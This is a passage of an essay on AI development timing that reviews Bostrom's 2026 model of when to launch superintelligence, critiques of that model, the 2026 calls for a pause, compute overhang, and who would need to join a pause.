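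Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) considered an acceleration that affects all sectors equally, but AI researchers would speed up software much more than medical trials or treaties. Wealth would also lag behind invention, while new weapons would be dangerous immediately. The paper is therefore a good argument against stopping technology in general, but only a weak one for speeding up AI.

### Bostrom's case for superintelligence soon

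In February 2026, Bostrom surprised many of his readers by arguing for speed. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when superintelligence should arrive if only the interests of people alive today count. He compares mortality to a fatal condition and building superintelligence to risky surgery that might cure it. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might be able to cure their diseases and reverse aging.

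His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, the average person alive today has about 40 years left. If it succeeds, everyone has the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Launching increases life expectancy if

(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

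so any risk below 97 percent is worth taking by this measure. The result depends heavily on defeating aging. If superintelligence only raised the remaining 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33 percent. Bostrom doesn't offer 97 percent as an acceptable risk, and most of the paper concerns the more realistic choice of when to launch.

Waiting gives researchers time to make the launch safer, but people die in the meantime. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch, *m*₁ the rate after a successful one, *p*₀ the risk of a launch today, and *r* the continuous rate at which safety work reduces that risk. Life expectancy is highest after a wait of

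(1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or immediately, if this comes out below zero. After that wait, the remaining risk is always

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

The starting risk has dropped out, so the model amounts to a simple rule, which is to wait until the risk has fallen to this threshold and then launch. Here are the thresholds from the formula, with the waits that Bostrom reports:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch once the risk is below | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if the risk starts at 50% |
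|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

In the second row, at a risk of 19 percent, another year of safety work would lower the risk by about two percentage points. But 2.5 percent of people would die during that year, and most of them would otherwise have had an 81 percent chance of a very long life. The two effects roughly cancel, so waiting longer has no net benefit. When safety work is very slow, people should launch at a much higher risk, because they would die before the risk fell much further.

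Bostrom's wait of 9.4 years becomes 11.3 if people value each future year 3 percent less than the one before. It falls to 6.7 if life after the launch is also twice as good, and rises to 8.4 if, in addition, extra years matter less to people who already have many. People who are old, ill or poor should want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable, so giving priority to the worst off shortens the wait. A treatment for aging that didn't need superintelligence would lengthen it a great deal. Bostrom says it might make sense to wait 50 years if people expected age-related decline to slow by 90 percent within five years.

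### Fast approach, slow arrival

The paper's practical advice comes from a model with two periods. The first lasts until somebody has a system that could be launched as artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term Bostrom doesn't define precisely. The second is a deliberate pause before deploying that system widely.

Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest at the start of the pause, when researchers can study the real system and use it to help with their work. In his scenarios, risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 3.6 months and 25 percent a year for the next twelve months. It then falls by 5 or 10 percent a year for five years, and by 2 percent a year after that.

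In one scenario in Bostrom's model, AGI is five years away and safety work cuts the risk by 10 percent a year until then. If launching today would carry a 20 percent risk, the best pause before launch lasts 3.6 months. If it would carry a 50 percent risk, the best pause lasts about 16 months. When the decision-maker can also shorten the five years before AGI, the best plan in the 20 percent case is to skip them and pause for 16 months, so the launch comes four years sooner. At Bostrom's rates, the risk at launch would then be 10.5 percent instead of 8.2 percent. In the model, the lives expected to be saved in those four years outweigh the extra risk.

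Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In a further version, the launch date depends on test results, so a system launches early if it keeps passing its tests and is held back if it keeps failing. He adds that this helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

The rates of safety progress are assumptions. The automated researchers described earlier give some support for a fast start, because they reduced several failures within hours once they had a model to work on and a test to score it. But researchers may lack good tests for the most dangerous behavior, in which case the risk wouldn't fall much in the first few months.

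### Who counts, and how fast people die

One of Bostrom's simplifications makes waiting look more harmful than it is. He assumes a constant death rate of 2.5 percent a year, which gives the right average of 40 remaining years, but most people die near the end of those years. His figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or less than 0.8 percent of the world's 8.2 billion people. Over the next few years, waiting would therefore lead to about a third as many deaths as the model assumes.

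The same formula can show how much this matters, and what changes if future generations count too. In every row below, the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year. The last row is based on maximizing humanity's chance of surviving, assuming a 0.1 percent yearly risk of some other existential catastrophe.

| What counts | Yearly cost of waiting | Launch once the risk is below | Wait |
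|---|---|---|---|
| Lives of existing people, Bostrom's death rate | 2.5% | 19% | 8 months |
| Lives of existing people, actual death rate | 0.76% | 6% | 11 years |
| Humanity's survival | 0.1% | 0.9% | 29 years |

(The 11 years is slightly too long, because the death rate of the people alive today will rise as they age.)

The correction matters less in some of Bostrom's other versions. With a 3 percent discount and a life twice as good after the launch, it changes his answer from not waiting at all to waiting about two and a half years. Nobody knows, also, whether safety work could keep reducing the risk by 10 percent a year for three decades. Still, the choice of whose interests to count changes the answer far more than most of the variables he examines.

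That choice also explains much of the contrast with his earlier work. The magazine article *Bostrom on AI development* (Mindplex, 2026) calls the paper "a striking evolution in his thinking". In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he argued that even very long delays could be worthwhile from an impersonal perspective, which gives weight to everyone who might ever live, if they made existential catastrophe less likely. His 2014 book put reducing existential risk first, at least from that perspective, but it also said that counting only existing people favors speed. The new paper works out the argument for existing people in detail and leaves the impersonal side for later.

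In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom accuses Bostrom of arguing for haste while leaving himself able to say that he only calculated what one moral view implies. Haggstrom thinks Bostrom is still responsible for choosing to publish this half of the analysis first, when the other half might come too late to matter.

Haggstrom also argues that the calculation leaves out what people want. Most people would be appalled by an offer of a thousand-year life in exchange for a substantial risk that everyone dies in 2030. Many care about future generations, or about humanity's survival for its own sake. The paper discusses how much people care about their grandchildren, but only those already alive. Haggstrom adds that it never mentions consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

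In the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, another critic applied the argument to earlier generations. The critic said that if people in the past had cared only about themselves, they should have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality, and humanity might not have survived. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the view he analyzed, all things considered. He thinks it could be part of a more plausible view and that it's useful to study the parts separately. As for consent, he compared the analysis to advice for a patient, who still makes the final decision.

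His reply is a reasonable defense of the paper as philosophy. Governments give great weight to the health of existing people, so someone should work out what that implies. But the surgery analogy obscures the problem of consent, because a patient risks only her own life, while anyone who launches superintelligence makes the choice for eight billion other people and everyone who might come after them.

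### Calls to slow down in 2026

By the summer of 2026, people in the industry were asking for more time. An open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for an extra year or two in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". Earlier in the year, Haggstrom had criticized him for insisting, in an essay that ended "We have no time to lose", that AI companies press on.

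In September 2026, the news agency ANI reported that Amodei had proposed three steps: placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace across the industry, and global cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed only to the first, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Evaluators may find problems that justify a delay, but their presence alone doesn't slow development. In November, METR found a roughly twofold acceleration at Anthropic, but the finding mostly covers the months before the essay, so it doesn't show whether the company slowed down afterwards.

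Ord doubts that self-improving AI will cause an intelligence explosion, but he still prefers a moratorium to a pause. A pause usually has an end date, whereas a moratorium can last until developers meet some condition, such as showing that a system is safe. A fixed date is easier to agree on, but it may arrive before anybody has solved the problem. A condition avoids this but lets opponents keep arguing about whether developers have met it. Bostrom worries that a temporary halt could become permanent in this way, and that nobody would ever get the benefits.

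Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They want a treaty with no end date that bans advanced AI, the computing infrastructure for it, and research into better algorithms. According to Bostrom, they still seem to favor building superintelligence eventually. They differ from him largely because they regard disaster as almost certain. In his own model, never launching is best if the risk is 99 percent and safety work makes no progress.

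President Trump opposes slowing down. In September 2026, Axios reported his view that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and the Associated Press reported his promise never to "stifle" AI. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown isn't necessary, and ETV Bharat reported that he pointed to his company's decision to delay a model over safety and security concerns. His example shows that a company can delay a product when it finds a problem, but not that companies will delay when the danger is uncertain and a rival is about to overtake them.

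### What would fill the extra time?

An extra year or two could be enough for some safeguards. In the earlier example of a danger that arrives in two years and a safeguard that takes 3.7, delaying the danger by 1.7 years closes the gap, as long as work on the safeguard continues. Two more years might have covered most of an effort like the American guidelines on recombinant DNA, but only a small part of one like the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

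A pause would be most useful for preparations that are limited by calendar time, such as building safety tests and checking whether the first automated researchers are honest. Companies could also use it to secure their models against theft. But a pause leaves people no safer if nobody has planned how to use it. A rule that also stopped researchers from running the most capable models would prevent much of this work.

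The timing of a pause matters as much as its length. At Bostrom's assumed rates, safety work in the first 16 months after AGI would cut the risk by almost half. Before AGI, safety work cuts the risk by 5 percent a year, so 16 months of it would cut the risk by only about 6 percent. He also warns that people who think an early pause was pointless may refuse a later one that would help more.

But a late pause has drawbacks. The company would already have a very powerful system, which its staff could misuse or a foreign government could steal. The decision to stop would come when the commercial and military temptation to continue was greatest. Someone who doubts that companies would resist that temptation has a good reason to want binding limits earlier, even if each month of an earlier pause improves safety less.

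More time would let people gather resources, understand the problem better and deal with the other challenges of an intelligence explosion. But Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* argues that it would also make authoritarian countries more likely to control more of the future. How much weight this deserves depends on how quickly those countries would catch up, which is hard to forecast.

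### Chips that pile up during a pause

A pause in training could also create what Bostrom calls an overhang, which would allow a sudden jump when training resumed. If companies stopped large training runs for two years but their stock of chips kept growing 3.3-fold a year, they would have about 11 times as many chips at the end. If researchers also kept making training three times as efficient each year, a company that devoted the same share of its chips to training could make its next run about 100 times as effective as its last.

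The pause would still have delayed the danger and given people time they could have used. But they would have lost the experience of living with the intermediate models. Ord worries that sudden progress skips the small failures from which societies learn, and that worry would then apply to a pause meant to make AI safer.

The factor of 100 is probably too high. Investors would buy fewer chips if companies couldn't use them for training, and progress in algorithms has depended on large experiments. Developers could also return to the frontier in several smaller steps, with tests after each. An agreement could require these steps or limit chip production. Without such terms, an overhang would probably reduce the value of a pause but not eliminate it.

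### Who would have to take part?

Bostrom finds a pause by the leading company alone relatively attractive because it needs no new authority and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he thinks the leader is only a few months ahead. A lead of three or four months would cover the first stage of his pause, in which the risk falls by about 30 percent on his assumptions. To extend the pause through the following year, the leader would need its rivals to stop too.

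A government could make every company in the country stop development. Bostrom thinks this would last longer, but he warns of pointless paperwork, developers who move abroad, and national security exemptions that shift the work to the military, where the public sees less of it. A rule that allowed development once a system met safety standards might be better than a ban in theory, though he expects officials to struggle to write the standards.

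An agreement between governments would close more of these gaps. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* argues that voluntary pauses by industry can't change the rivalry between states, because each fears that the other will gain a decisive advantage. A treaty would have to address that fear. Bostrom worries that a loose agreement would leave AI to the countries least willing to cooperate, and that strict global enforcement could become oppressive or make the halt permanent. He is more hopeful about a short, limited deal. If American and Chinese projects were equally advanced when dangerous systems were close, both countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centers were idle.

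Such a deal would be easier to check than a ban on research, because a large data center uses a lot of electricity and is hard to hide, while a few researchers looking for better algorithms need only a small number of chips. The agreement that is easiest to verify would therefore let algorithms keep improving, so negotiators would have to decide in advance how quickly companies could use those improvements when the pause ended.
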